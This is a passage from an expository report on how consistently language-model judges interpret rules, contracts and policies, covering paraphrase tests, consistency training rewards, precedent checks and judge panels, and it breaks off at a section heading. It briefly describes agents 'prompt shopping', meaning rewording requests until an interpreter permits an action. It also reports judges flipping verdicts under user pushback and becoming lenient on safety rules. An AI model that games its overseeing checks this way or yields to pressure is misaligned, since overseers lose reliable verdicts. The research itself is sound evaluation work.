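The legal scholars David Hoffman and Yonathan Arbel have argued that language models could make contract interpretation cheaper and more consistent. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) reports that they tested this on five scenarios, with 20 machine-written paraphrases of each. Jonathan Choi extended the test to 2,000 paraphrases per scenario. According to *Prompting from the bench*, he had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 reword the scenario, the question and the disputed term, then measured the relative probability of the two possible answers. He found that various models were considerably sensitive to wording, regardless of how they were trained or how he processed their output.

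*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) objects that Choi reports how widely the answers spread but not how often the verdict flips. The objection is fair, because a wide spread might come from cases like A, where the wording never changes the verdict. But the objection doesn't establish how high the flip rate was.

*Prompting from the bench* does count how often verdicts flip. Its researchers took 138 short scenarios about insurance claims, based on real policies, and wrote nine formats of the coverage question by hand, keeping the policy and the facts the same. The formats asked whether the policy covered the claim, whether it did not, whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement to either effect, and which of two listed options was right. The researchers tested 15 models, including GPT-4, several Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters, and the much older GPT-2, which was the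 smallest. Most had little training beyond learning to predict text and follow instructions.

Across 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, the verdict was the same in all nine formats in only nine cases. The table covers three of the models. Its second column is calculated from the paper's counts. R² is the share of variation in people's answers that the model's probabilities account for, in whichever format fitted best.

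| Model | Same verdict in all nine formats | Verdicts against the model's own majority | R² with people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5 of 138 | 18% | 0.60 |
| Llama 70B, instruction-tuned | 0 of 138 | 29% | 0.52 |
| Llama 1B, instruction-tuned | 0 of 138 | 44% | 0.01 |

Much of this instability probably comes from a tendency to answer "yes". A model that always answers "yes" and always picks the first option will find the claim covered in five of the nine formats and not covered in the other four. The small Llama model split five to four on 129 of the 138 scenarios, and it called every claim covered when the question was a plain yes or no. Paraphrases that never reverse the question would have made that model look perfectly stable. Negation doesn't explain all of the instability, though, because the models were unanimous on only 33 per cent of the scenarios even without the four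 formats that caused most of it.

*Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, by Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues, supplied the human answers. It asked more than 1,300 people about the same scenarios and collected about 30 answers to each. GPT-4 matched these answers best. With a cut-off chosen to fit the human data, its probabilities predicted the majority's answer 83 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for always answering "covered". Some of its errors were large. In one scenario, an artist fills her bath with paint, the bath cracks and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers a "flow of water from an internal source". Only 17 per cent of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage. The nine-format study did not test its formats on people, who also find double negatives hard, so it cannot show how much steadier a human reader would have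 been.

### Newer models

Reasoning models seem to be much more stable. *Prompting from the bench* describes a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, who tested GPT-5 on similar scenarios with fewer formats and new human answers. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5's verdicts were relatively robust to the changes but still did not correlate well with people's.

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models ten moral dilemmas in two wordings each. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B, each with reasoning on and off. Every model kept its verdict on nine or ten pairs, for a total of 94 matches in 100 comparisons. But all the comparisons use the same ten pairs, and the uncertainty on each model's score is about 20 percentage points either way. Madur wrote the scenarios himself, and no panel checked them.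 Some of the six changed verdicts may be noise, since rerunning the same prompt changed the verdict on up to 7 of 100 scenarios.

A larger study from Meta, *Jagged Judges* (2026), tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on judging tasks such as spotting unsafe responses, using items on which judges were likely to be uncertain. The models changed between 2 and 9 per cent of their verdicts when the researchers repeated the prompt, added a random 64-character string to it, or swapped the order of two arguments. Claude 4.6 Opus was the most stable under these changes, at 2 per cent, but it changed 44 per cent of its verdicts when a user kept pushing back.

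These results suggest that the extreme instability of older models has mostly disappeared, at least for changes of format. Greater size alone may not explain this, because *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) reports that legal models remain sensitive to superficial formatting and that the problem grows with scale. Neither Madur nor *Jagged Judges* reworded a rule while keeping the facts fixed, which is the change a developer most needs to test before editing a company policy.

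Rewording the facts is the more pressing risk at run time, because the acting agent writes the request. *Prompting from the bench* warns of "prompt shopping", in which someone with an interest in the outcome rephrases the question until the model gives the answer they want. An agent trained to finish tasks can learn to do the same.

### Whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning

Every flip rate assumes that the rewordings mean the same as the original, but in law a small change of wording can change the meaning. Replacing "shall" with "may" in "the agent shall refer new recipients to the privacy board" turns a duty into a choice. A model asked to vary the sentence's style could easily make that change, and an interpreter would then be right to change its verdict.

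Ordinary synonyms can also change a rule's meaning. Replacing "third parties" with "outside companies" in the customer-data rule nearly settles C, and replacing "share" with "sell" would allow the upload. Replacing defined terms is even riskier. "Widow" and "surviving spouse" are close in everyday English but not in the tax code, as Alice's case showed.

*Jagged Judges* avoids paraphrases because small changes in wording can greatly alter the interpretation of a policy or constitution. A random string cannot change what a rule requires, but it is a weak test because nobody expects a company's staff to type one. The controlled variants in *Prompting from the bench* fall between random strings and paraphrases. Anyone can confirm, without knowing insurance law, that "Is John covered?" and "Is John not covered?" ask for the same information. Choi's machine paraphrases changed more of the text,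 so they tested more of what could go wrong in practice, but some of the variation he found may come from changes in meaning.

To test rewordings of the rule itself, a developer needs people to check them. The developer can ask the privacy officer, for example, whether she would let the company publish the new sentence in place of the old one. One checker is not enough, because people tend to overestimate how many others share their reading of a contract, as Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues found. Several checkers may disagree, as the annotators in *JUDGEBERT* did, so it is safest to keep only the rewordings that every checker accepts. The remaining rewordings are mild, however, so testing with them underestimates the flip rate.

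### Edits that should change the verdict

Invariance needs a partner, which is sensitivity: changing the verdict when a change in the rule or the facts ought to change it. Testers measure it with minimally edited pairs. For the customer-data rule, a set might look like this:

| Case | Edit | Verdict before | Verdict after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker sale (A) | Every customer signed a form agreeing to this sale | Violation | No violation |
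| Parcel carrier (B) | The carrier will also use the address for its own advertising | No violation | Violation |
| Subcontractor (C) | The rule now reads "third parties, including contractors" | Unsettled | Violation |
| Statistics (D) | Every group contains at least 1,000 customers | Unsure | No violation |

The third edit changes the rule, and the others change the facts. An interpreter should get credit for a case only if it keeps its verdict on all the paraphrases and changes it on the edit. An interpreter that always answers "violation" then scores zero.

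Some edits of this kind are tiny. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a benchmark for finding flaws in contracts, cites a dispute over a casino, *Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino*. The contract omitted one clause, a waiver of consequential damages, which led to a liability of $14.5 million, more than twenty times the contract's fee. An interpreter that has learned to ignore small differences in wording could miss such an omission.

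Testers can also change the authority that an interpreter cites and check whether the verdict changes, as *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) does with legal authority. If an interpreter quotes a new privacy board ruling against contractors and still permits the upload in C, the quotation did not affect its decision.

### Rewarding agreement across paraphrases

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) presents PS-GRPO, a method that uses invariance as a training signal for systems that fetch documents and answer questions from them.

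1. A large model writes paraphrases of each training question. Six wordings go into a group.
2. The model under training answers each wording four times, which gives 24 answers.
3. Each answer's reward is its average similarity to the answers given to the other five wordings. The software measures similarity by overlap in words and short phrases, and compares each answer with only three others to save time.
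4. GRPO compares the four answers to the same wording and makes the higher-scoring ones more probable.

For questions with a known short answer, the researchers rewarded similarity and correctness equally. For open-ended questions, they rewarded similarity alone and added a small penalty for drifting from the original model, to prevent the model from gaming the reward. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A judge model decided whether answers to different wordings conveyed the same information.

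| Question set | Reward | Same information across wordings | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (short answers) | Similarity and correctness | 78% → 91% | 56% → 77% |
| ELI5 (open-ended) | Similarity only | 63% → 73% | 74% → 78% |
| Natural Questions (open-ended) | Similarity only | 53% → 59% | 61% → 59% |

Consistency improved everywhere, while accuracy on the open-ended questions barely changed. Training on similarity did better than two earlier kinds of consistency training, which fine-tune a model on chosen answers to paraphrased questions. Both earlier methods made the model less consistent on ELI5. In a separate test on TriviaQA with a smaller model, rewarding correctness alone gave 54 per cent correct answers, rewarding similarity alone gave 51.5 per cent, and rewarding both gave 60 per cent.

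This probably would not carry over to verdicts. A trivia question has countless wrong answers, so wrong answers seldom resemble one another, and a reward for similarity tends to favour the right one. An interpreter chooses from only three verdicts, so its wrong verdicts can easily be identical.

For the parcel carrier (B), the correct verdict is "no violation". Suppose an interpreter that leans towards reading the rule literally answers "violation" in 11 of its 20 answers to the other five wordings and "no violation" in 9. For the wording being scored, it gives each verdict twice. The two wrong answers earn 11/20 = 0.55 and the two right ones 9/20 = 0.45. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if the split had been 19 to 1. Training therefore turns a slight lean towards the wrong reading into a firm one, while the flip rate falls.

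A label for B prevents this, since right answers then receive a reward of 1.45 and wrong ones 0.55. C has no label, so the reward would entrench whichever reading was ahead when training began. Sensitivity pairs can still help somewhat with C. Nobody may know whether the upload is a violation, but everyone can agree that the case for calling it one is stronger if the contract lets the subcontractor resell the records. A developer could reward the interpreter for reporting a higher probability after that edit, without deciding the original case.

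### Necessary for settled cases and never sufficient

If a case has one correct verdict, an interpreter that gives different verdicts on two equivalent wordings of it must be wrong at least once. Across settled cases, the error rate is therefore at least half the flip rate. If verdicts differ between the two wordings in 10 per cent of these cases, at least 5 per cent of all the verdicts are wrong. The developer can calculate this minimum without labelled verdicts.

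The argument is weaker for C, because switching between two defensible readings does not misread the rule. It is still arbitrary to permit an upload under one ordering of the facts and block it under another. An interpreter that answers "unsettled", or reports how readers divide, should do so in every wording. Models may not be good at this. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found that models' answers to 25 questions about what is reasonable were broadly in line with people's but more uniform, so a perfectly stable answer to C could hide a real division among readers.

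Consistent verdicts are never enough to show that a model interprets a rule faithfully. GPT-5 with reasoning was stable and still diverged from ordinary readers. *Beyond Words* (Scher, 2025) describes a case in which models gave consistent answers that conflicted with a court's ruling. A robber had held a cashier at gunpoint, and his sentence depended on whether he had "physically restrained" the man. Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each what the phrase ordinarily means. The definitions varied a little but always required bodily contact or a device such as a rope. The court, with Newsom agreeing, held that pointing the gun was enough. The models may have been right about ordinary meaning and the court right about the sentencing guideline, but repeating the question would not settle whether they were.

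## Consistency across cases and across rules

Rewording tests compare an interpreter's verdicts on a single case. A developer can also compare its verdicts on different cases, since courts and privacy boards should treat like cases alike. If an interpreter blocks one transfer and permits another that is plainly worse, the developer can tell without an answer key that at least one verdict is wrong.

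Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put such tests in a general form:

P(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here x₁ and x₂ are cases and f(x) is the model's answer to x. P is a relation between the cases that a person can check, and Q is a relation that must hold between the correct answers when P holds. If the model's answers break Q, at least one of them is wrong, but the test doesn't show which. For paraphrase invariance, P means "x₁ and x₂ describe the same events" and Q means "the verdicts are equal". For like cases, P means "x₂ is at least as bad as x₁" and Q means "if x₁ is a violation, so is x₂", so the developer has to decide when one case is at least as bad as another.

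### A fortiori reasoning from decided cases

The philosopher John Horty (2025) formalises how past decisions constrain later ones. He describes a case as a list of factors, which are facts that favour one side or the other. In the simplest version, the a fortiori model, a past decision binds a later court only if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won the earlier one.

*When Precedents Clash* (2024) expresses this condition with sets. Let V(c) be the factors in case c that favour a violation, and N(c) the factors that favour no violation. If the privacy board found a violation in a past case p, a new case c must also be a violation whenever

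V(p) ⊆ V(c) and N(c) ⊆ N(p)

In words, c has every factor that favoured a violation in p, and p has every factor that weighs against a violation in c. If the past ruling was "no violation", V and N change places.

Suppose the board made the catalogue ruling and also refused to let a polling firm have customers' addresses for the firm's own surveys, even though the privacy notice mentioned "research partners".

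| Factor | Favours | Polling firm (ruled a violation) | Broker sale (A) | Catalogue printer (ruled no violation) | Subcontractor (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient is a separate company | Violation | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Recipient may use the data for its own ends | Violation | yes | yes | – | – |
| Data include purchase histories | Violation | – | – | – | yes |
| Contract limits use to the company's instructions | No violation | – | – | yes | yes |
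| Privacy notice mentions such recipients | No violation | yes | – | – | yes |

The broker sale has both factors that favoured a violation in the polling case, and it lacks the privacy notice that favoured the polling firm. It must therefore be a violation, even though the board has never ruled on a broker.

The subcontractor in case C has the same kind of contract as the printer, but the upload also includes purchase histories, which the printer never received. Neither ruling decides case C, so an interpreter can give any verdict on it without contradicting the board. If the company removed the purchase histories, the catalogue ruling would require a verdict of "no violation".

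Horty's main proposal, the reason model, also includes the court's reason. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) defines a precedent in this model as a set of facts, a reason and an outcome. Suppose the customers had also asked for the catalogue. The a fortiori model would then leave even the trimmed upload undecided, because nobody asked for analytics. But the board relied only on the contract, so it ranked the contract above the fact that the printer was a separate company. The trimmed upload has the same contract and nothing further against it, so the reason model still requires "no violation". Horty's article *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* describes courts as gradually building a shared ranking of reasons in this way.

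Past rulings can also contradict one another. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which one plaintiff wins and another plaintiff with a stronger claim loses. The two precedents then require opposite outcomes in a third case. A developer can search the board's rulings for such pairs before training and ask the board to resolve them.

These checks are only as reliable as the list of factors. If an annotator forgets the purchase histories, the catalogue ruling will seem to settle C. Someone also has to decide whether a privacy notice favours permission, and that question is part of the dispute over what "consent" means. Two rulings leave most new cases open, so a reward for respecting precedent would provide no training signal for those cases.

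### Contradictions where nobody knows the answer

Fluri and colleagues tested models on chess positions, forecasts and legal judgments, where a person can rarely tell whether a single answer is right. Rotating or mirroring a chess board without pawns or castling doesn't change who is winning. Yet it often changed the evaluations of Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays better than any human and scores positions from −1 to 1. Across 200,000 such positions, the evaluation changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 per cent and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent. In the legal test, adding crimes to a suspect's record sometimes made GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, more likely to grant bail.

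The results for GPT-3.5-turbo are weak evidence about current models, but the chess test still shows that random sampling can miss many inconsistencies. A search designed to find inconsistent evaluations found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. An acting agent that learns which requests get permission is in effect running a similar search on the interpreter, so a low failure rate on random cases may understate how often the interpreter will fail in use.

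Fluri and colleagues assume that every question has a correct answer, even if nobody knows it. C may not have one, so a contradiction there, as with rewordings, would show only that the interpreter's choices are arbitrary.

Later work applies the same idea to judge models that assess several criteria. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' verdicts on separate criteria with their verdicts on a whole checklist. On a set of medical conversations, the open model Qwen3-32B gave identical verdicts both ways in only 36 per cent of conversations. Random variation doesn't explain this, because repeated evaluations by the same judge agreed at least 98 per cent of the time.

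Yu and colleagues trained models to judge a whole checklist as they would judge each criterion separately. The model assesses the full checklist, and a second copy of it, the teacher, processes each part of that assessment with only the matching criterion in its prompt. Training then moves the model's word probabilities towards the teacher's. On scientific questions, the share of responses that received identical verdicts whether the criteria were judged together or separately rose from 22 to 59 per cent for Qwen3-8B. On the medical conversations, it stayed at 36 per cent for Qwen3-32B.

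The teacher changes slowly during training, which is meant to stop the model's errors from reinforcing themselves. After each step, it moves 0.1 per cent of the way towards the model. At that rate, the original model would account for about 37 per cent of the teacher after 1,000 steps (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), so a persistent error could still reach the teacher.

### Fifty-seven rules together and one at a time

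Liao and colleagues studied this problem with rules for AI conduct. They tested six judge models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemma-4-31B, GPT-OSS-120B, Olmo-3-32B and Muse-Glimmer-30B. Each model judged 500 scenarios, each with a user's prompt and an AI's response, against 57 short rules based on OpenAI's Model Spec. The judges saw all the rules together in one call and each rule alone in a separate call, and the researchers repeated every call five times.

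A response breaks the ruleset if it breaks any rule. If no rule is broken but the judge is unsure about one, it should be unsure about the whole set. With "violation" coded as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "no violation" as 0, a consistent judge's verdict on the ruleset C in scenario s equals its highest single-rule verdict:

Y_C(s) = max Y_cᵢ(s)

In one scenario, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the AI gave a dose and said it would probably try it. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it was given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when it was given all 57 rules.

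With two randomly chosen rules, the judges were inconsistent in roughly 10 to 30 per cent of scenarios, compared with 40 to 80 per cent with all 57. Most of the change came from the judges becoming more lenient. Depending on the judge, 65 to 79 per cent of the rules had a significantly different violation rate in the two settings, and the rate was almost always lower with the full ruleset. Many of the largest drops were for style rules, such as "Be warm", but the judges also became more lenient about some of the rules that OpenAI ranks highest, such as the one on preventing imminent real-world harm.

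When the judges had to list a verdict for every rule before judging the whole set, their overall verdict almost always matched their list. But the list differed from the verdicts they gave when judging each rule alone, so the problem was not simply that they combined verdicts badly.

Requiring such a list didn't reliably help. Compared with a plain question about the whole ruleset, it reduced inconsistency for three judges, including GPT-OSS-120B, whose rate fell from 63 to 47 per cent, but increased it for Muse-Glimmer-30B and Claude Haiku 5.5. Restoring the Model Spec's ranking of rules also helped three judges and made the same two worse. Even when Liao and colleagues counted missed violations only for the highest-ranking rules, every judge was inconsistent in at least 20 per cent of scenarios.

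### Training towards the single-rule verdicts

An interpreter could avoid the problem by judging every rule separately, but this would take 57 calls for each action. Liao and colleagues instead trained Gemma-4-31B to reach the same result in one call. Their anchor, a frozen copy of the model, judged each rule twice for every training scenario.

Let pᵢ be the share of the frozen copy's two verdicts on rule i that are not "violation", and let qᵢ be the share that are "no violation". The reward, which is the estimated chance of matching the anchor, is then:

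| Verdict on the full ruleset | Reward |
|---|---|
| Violation | 1 − p₁p₂…p₅₇ |
| Unsure | p₁p₂…p₅₇ − q₁q₂…q₅₇ |
| No violation | q₁q₂…q₅₇ |

Suppose the frozen copy gives two verdicts on each rule. For two of the rules, it answers "violation" once and "no violation" once, and for the others it answers "no violation" both times. The reward is then 1 − ½ × ½ = 0.75 for "violation", 0.25 for "no violation" and 0 for "unsure".

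This reward had several safeguards. The model earned 0.1 for listing a verdict on every rule and 0.3 more if its overall verdict matched that complete list. An invalid answer earned nothing. To keep training from changing how the model judged single rules, the software also penalised it for drifting from the frozen copy's answers to single-rule prompts.

Liao and colleagues also changed how GRPO calculates advantages. They divided by the standard deviation of rewards across a whole batch (32 answers to four prompts) instead of across each prompt's eight answers. This prevents a tiny difference in reward between answers to the same prompt from becoming a large advantage, as had happened with the small completion bonus.

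Inconsistency on held-out scenarios fell from 0.709 to 0.375. It also fell when the researchers compared the trained model with its own new single-rule verdicts. The model's reasoning about the full ruleset grew from an average of about 1,600 tokens to 2,200, and it discussed individual rules in more depth. The table shows how many verdicts changed for Gemma and for the much smaller Qwen3-8B, which the researchers trained the same way.

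| | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single-rule verdicts that changed | 3.7% | 10.3% |
| Full-ruleset verdicts that changed | 36.4% | 81.6% |
| Full-ruleset verdicts after training | All three in use | Almost always "violation" |

Qwen's inconsistency also fell substantially, so the consistency score alone would not have shown that its answer was nearly constant. The single-rule verdicts would not have shown this either, because those still varied.

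Before using GRPO, Liao and colleagues tried supervised training on worked examples. Consistent examples were hard to generate because the models were so often inconsistent, and the trained models did poorly on new scenarios. By contrast, Yu and colleagues found that supervised training made a Qwen model about as consistent as their own method did. They made their examples by joining separate verdicts together, so they didn't have to wait for the model to give a consistent answer, and they used at most ten criteria at a time. But supervised training changed the model's separate verdicts more, leaving 89 per cent in agreement with the original model's, compared with 93 per cent under their own method.

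### Rewriting the rules

Liao and colleagues also tried to reduce inconsistency by changing the rules rather than the judge. Their procedure, RuleForge, extends earlier work by He and colleagues on refining rules.

1. One model writes scenarios that are hard to judge under the current rules.
2. A panel of judges, made by giving Gemma-4-31B twelve different interpretive strategies, gives verdicts on them. The more evenly the verdicts are spread, the more ambiguous the rules are.
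3. Another model edits the rules to reduce this ambiguity. It loses reward for edits that depart from the original intent, as scored by a model using a rubric.
4. The cycle repeats, with harder scenarios added once the panel mostly agrees.

The researchers ran RuleForge ten times and kept the two rulesets with the highest final reward. On 500 held-out scenarios, these made 17.8 and 21.4 per cent of the judge's verdicts newly consistent, and 4.0 per cent newly inconsistent. Both rulesets added exceptions to individual rules. In one, for example, the rule on warmth no longer applies when the user asks for a different tone.

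The two rulesets also resolve conflicts between rules differently. One puts the rules on safety and law above all others. Under the other, the judge must "prioritize the user's explicit prompt instructions", and safety and law come second. If a user explicitly asks for dangerous information, the two rulesets can require opposite verdicts. The real Model Spec doesn't let users override its highest safety rules, yet both rulesets had a perfect score for preserving the original intent.

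Liao and colleagues consider both rulesets valid readings of their simplified version, which had no ranking. They say people should check every revision and the designers should choose the ranking. The example shows why, since neither the consistency score nor the intent score would have alerted a developer to the change.

### Choosing between the two anchors

Liao and colleagues consider it equally valid to train in the other direction, so that single-rule verdicts match full-ruleset verdicts. Lawyers have a reason to prefer this direction. Under the whole-text canon, a principle of interpretation that Liao and colleagues cite, "text must be construed as a whole", because one provision can limit another.

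Suppose the company adds the rule "give carriers the addresses they need to deliver orders". An interpreter given only the customer-data rule might still block the parcel carrier (B), but one given both rules has a clear reason to permit the delivery. In Liao and colleagues' procedure, a single-rule prompt includes another rule only if it is a general rule about how to apply the others or if the rule being judged refers to it. The customer-data rule doesn't mention carriers, so the anchor would lack the exception, and training would teach the interpreter to ignore that exception.

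Some of the leniency that Liao and colleagues found may therefore be good interpretation. Their ruleset contains both "Be concise and conversational" and a rule to adapt length to the user's objectives. A long answer to someone who asked for detail seems to violate the conciseness rule when a judge reads that rule alone, but not when the judge reads the two together.

Other cases look more like inattention. A passenger who felt "a bit buzzed" asked whether to take the wheel from a drunker driver, and the AI said yes. When GPT-OSS-120B saw only the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour, it judged that the response broke it. When it saw all 57 rules, it dismissed that rule in two sentences, calling the advice safe, and didn't cite any other rule as a reason for an exception.

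A developer can tell these explanations apart by adding rules to the prompt in stages. If adding irrelevant rules changes the verdict, the interpreter has made an error. Yu and colleagues use a similar test by adding criteria from unrelated conversations. If the verdict changes only when a relevant rule is added, the interpreter may be reading the rules as a whole.

*RubricEval* (2026), a benchmark with 3,486 quality-controlled examples, offers some support for the single-rule anchor. It reports that judges are more accurate when they assess one criterion at a time rather than a whole checklist. But its criteria test whether a response followed instructions, so the result may not carry over to rules that limit one another.

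### False alarms across 57 rules

Single-rule verdicts have another weakness, because even rare errors add up. Suppose a response breaks no rules, but a judge that sees one rule at a time wrongly reports a violation 2 per cent of the time, independently for each rule. With two rules, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 4 per cent. With 57 rules, it is

1 − 0.98⁵⁷ ≈ 68 per cent

A judge that correctly found no violation of the full ruleset would then look inconsistent, and too lenient, in about two thirds of such cases. Its apparent inconsistency would also grow with the number of rules, as it did in the experiment.

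Liao and colleagues partly answer this objection in an appendix. They recalculated inconsistency using the median of the five verdicts on each rule, so a false alarm counts only if it occurs in at least three of the five calls. If the 2 per cent errors were independent from call to call, only about 0.4 per cent of cases with 57 rules would still contain a false alarm. The measured inconsistency barely changed, so random variation between calls is not its main cause.

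However, taking the median doesn't remove errors that a judge repeats. If a judge consistently misreads a rule in 2 per cent of scenarios, all five calls give the same false alarm, and the 68 per cent figure still applies. The high self-agreement that Yu and colleagues measured suggests that many of a judge's errors could repeat in this way. The lower violation rates for individual rules don't exclude this possibility, because false alarms on rules judged alone would produce the same pattern.

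One of the published examples may be such a false alarm. A user who felt that nothing was real asked for proof that they were human. The AI suggested several physical tests, including lightly touching the back of the throat with a toothbrush handle, and advised seeing a doctor if the feeling persisted. Gemma-4-31B went back and forth at length before finding a violation when it was given only the rule on preventing imminent harm, but found none when it was given the full ruleset.

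False alarms would also distort training. In the example with a 2 per cent error rate, "violation" would earn an average reward of 0.68 and the correct answer only 0.32, so training would teach the interpreter to report violations that don't exist. This could explain why Qwen3-8B almost always answered "violation" after training. But most of the responses may really have broken at least one of the 57 rules, since many of the rules are broad demands about style.

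The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it has no human labels for the disputed verdicts. A developer could have people label a random sample of them, one rule at a time but with the full ruleset available. If the labels for a rule usually agree with the single-rule verdicts, as they might for the ban on encouraging illicit behaviour, it is reasonable to train the model toward those verdicts. If they usually agree with the full-ruleset verdicts, as they might for conciseness, the developer should train toward those instead.

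## Agreement among several interpreters

A developer who doubts one interpreter's verdict can collect several verdicts and count how many agree. Like the consistency checks, this needs no answer key. What the count measures depends on where the verdicts come from.

- Many samples from one model show how firmly that model holds its reading. An interpreter that calls the parcel carrier (B) a violation in 19 samples out of 20 is firm and wrong.
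- One model under different interpretive instructions shows whether the verdict depends on a theory of reading. Told to read literally and then to read by purpose, a good interpreter should block the broker sale (A) both times but may change its verdict on the subcontractor upload (C).
- Different models show whether different training has led to the same reading.

### The arithmetic of a jury

The case for panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who worked out in 1785 how often a majority is right. Suppose five judges each get 80 per cent of cases right, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least three are right about a case is

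0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.328 + 0.410 + 0.205 ≈ 0.94

The gain depends on how independent the judges' errors are. In the table, every judge is right 80 per cent of the time, and only the overlap between their errors changes.

| Errors | Majority of five is right | Majority of a very large panel is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 94% | nearly 100% |
| All judges misread the same 10% of cases and otherwise err independently | 89% | 90% |
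| All judges misread the same 20% of cases | 80% | 80% |

Sampling one model five times usually gives a result near the bottom row. Suppose a model gives the right verdict in 95 per cent of its samples on four fifths of the cases, and in only 20 per cent of its samples on the rest. Its samples are right 80 per cent of the time overall, and a majority vote of five is right 81 per cent of the time. The gain is small because voting removes occasional errors on the easy cases but makes errors more frequent on the hard ones.

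A majority vote is less accurate than a single judge when each judge is more likely to be wrong than right. If each of five independent judges has a 40 per cent chance of correctly permitting the parcel in B, the majority permits it only 32 per cent of the time. In C, there may be no right verdict until the privacy board rules.

### How independent different models are

To tell whether two models share errors, a developer needs some cases with known answers, because the models also agree when both are right. If each model is wrong on 20 per cent of those cases, independent errors would overlap on 4 per cent. If both are wrong on the same 15 per cent, the correlation between their errors is (0.15 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69, and consulting the second model adds little information.

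The evidence suggests that models' errors overlap. In Zhou's mathematics experiment, after a model was trained to satisfy one judge, judges from other families also accepted more of its wrong answers, which would be unlikely if each family made different errors. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared three judge models on whether a response's reasoning supported its answer. OpenAI's o3 agreed more with another OpenAI model (a kappa of 0.75) than with Google's Gemini 3 Flash (0.65). The sample was very small, and judges can agree because they are both right as well as because they make the same error, but the figures fit the suspicion that a panel of models from one developer is weaker than a mixed one.

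The most relevant evidence for rule interpretation comes from He and colleagues, who had five models judge whether AI responses complied with various principles. The models judged once with no guidance, once with an instruction to read the principle narrowly and once with an instruction to read it broadly. When the narrow and broad readings gave opposite verdicts, each model's unguided verdicts matched the broad reading more often on average. The pattern varied by principle, with the broad reading dominating entirely on one about minimising existential risks and most models reading one about avoiding toxicity and racism narrowly. A panel of such models could be unanimous because its members share a tendency to read a principle broadly or narrowly, even where the text leaves the question open.

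### A panel of reasonable interpreters

He and colleagues built their whole method on panels. They call an interpretive strategy reasonable if it relies on the rule's text, has some legal or practical justification and reasons without contradicting itself. They then measure how evenly a set of reasonable interpreters splits on a scenario s under a ruleset C:

D_C(s) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

P(y) is the share of interpreters who give verdict y, and the sum runs over the possible verdicts. This quantity is the entropy. If three of five judges find that C violates the customer-data rule and two find that it doesn't, the entropy is −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.97. A split of four to one gives 0.72, and a unanimous panel gives 0. Entropy doesn't depend on which verdict won, so a panel that unanimously blocks the parcels in B also scores 0.

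The panel consisted of five open models: two Qwen, two Gemma and one Llama. He and colleagues reworded 56 principles from Anthropic's earlier constitution as direct requirements, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity". They drew 5,000 test scenarios at random from WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with chatbots. To save computing, they had the panel judge all 56 rules on only 1,000 of these conversations, and used the full 5,000 for the five rules the panel had disagreed on most.

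For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, the figure was above 85 per cent. One requires a response to "clearly recognize" a right to universal equality and fair treatment, and the other requires it to indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

Some of this disagreement is probably about whether the rule applies. A randomly chosen conversation may be a request for a pasta recipe. A literal judge would say the recipe fails to recognise universal equality, while another would say the rule doesn't apply. He and colleagues point out that Constitutional AI has no step that checks whether a principle applies to the case, so judges have to decide this implicitly.

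### Giving every judge the same instruction

He and colleagues tried to reduce the disagreement with twelve interpretive instructions. Two are general approaches, "narrow" (modelled on textualism) and "broad" (modelled on purposivism). The other ten come from canons of construction, the rules of thumb lawyers use to read statutes. One tells the reader not to add what the text leaves out. All five models received the same instruction in each condition.

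On each of the five rules, the panel disagreed most, or nearly most, when it had no instruction. Many instructions reduced disagreement about a rule against unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

The comparison somewhat favours the instructions, because He and colleagues chose the five rules for their high disagreement without any instruction. A rule on which the instructions increased disagreement was therefore less likely to be in the test. He and colleagues also argue that restricting the set of permitted strategies can't increase entropy, since there are fewer to draw from. This holds if only one strategy remains and every judge follows it perfectly, but not in general. If twelve strategies split ten to two, the entropy is 0.65. Keeping only the two dissenting strategies and two of the others makes the split two to two and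 raises the entropy to 1.

Even when an instruction makes judges agree, the developer has chosen the reading by choosing the instruction. Telling the whole panel to read narrowly might well produce a unanimous verdict on B in favour of stopping the parcels. The experiment shows that a developer who has already settled on a standard of correctness should state it in the prompt, because models otherwise apply different standards.

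### Rewriting the rule until the panel agrees

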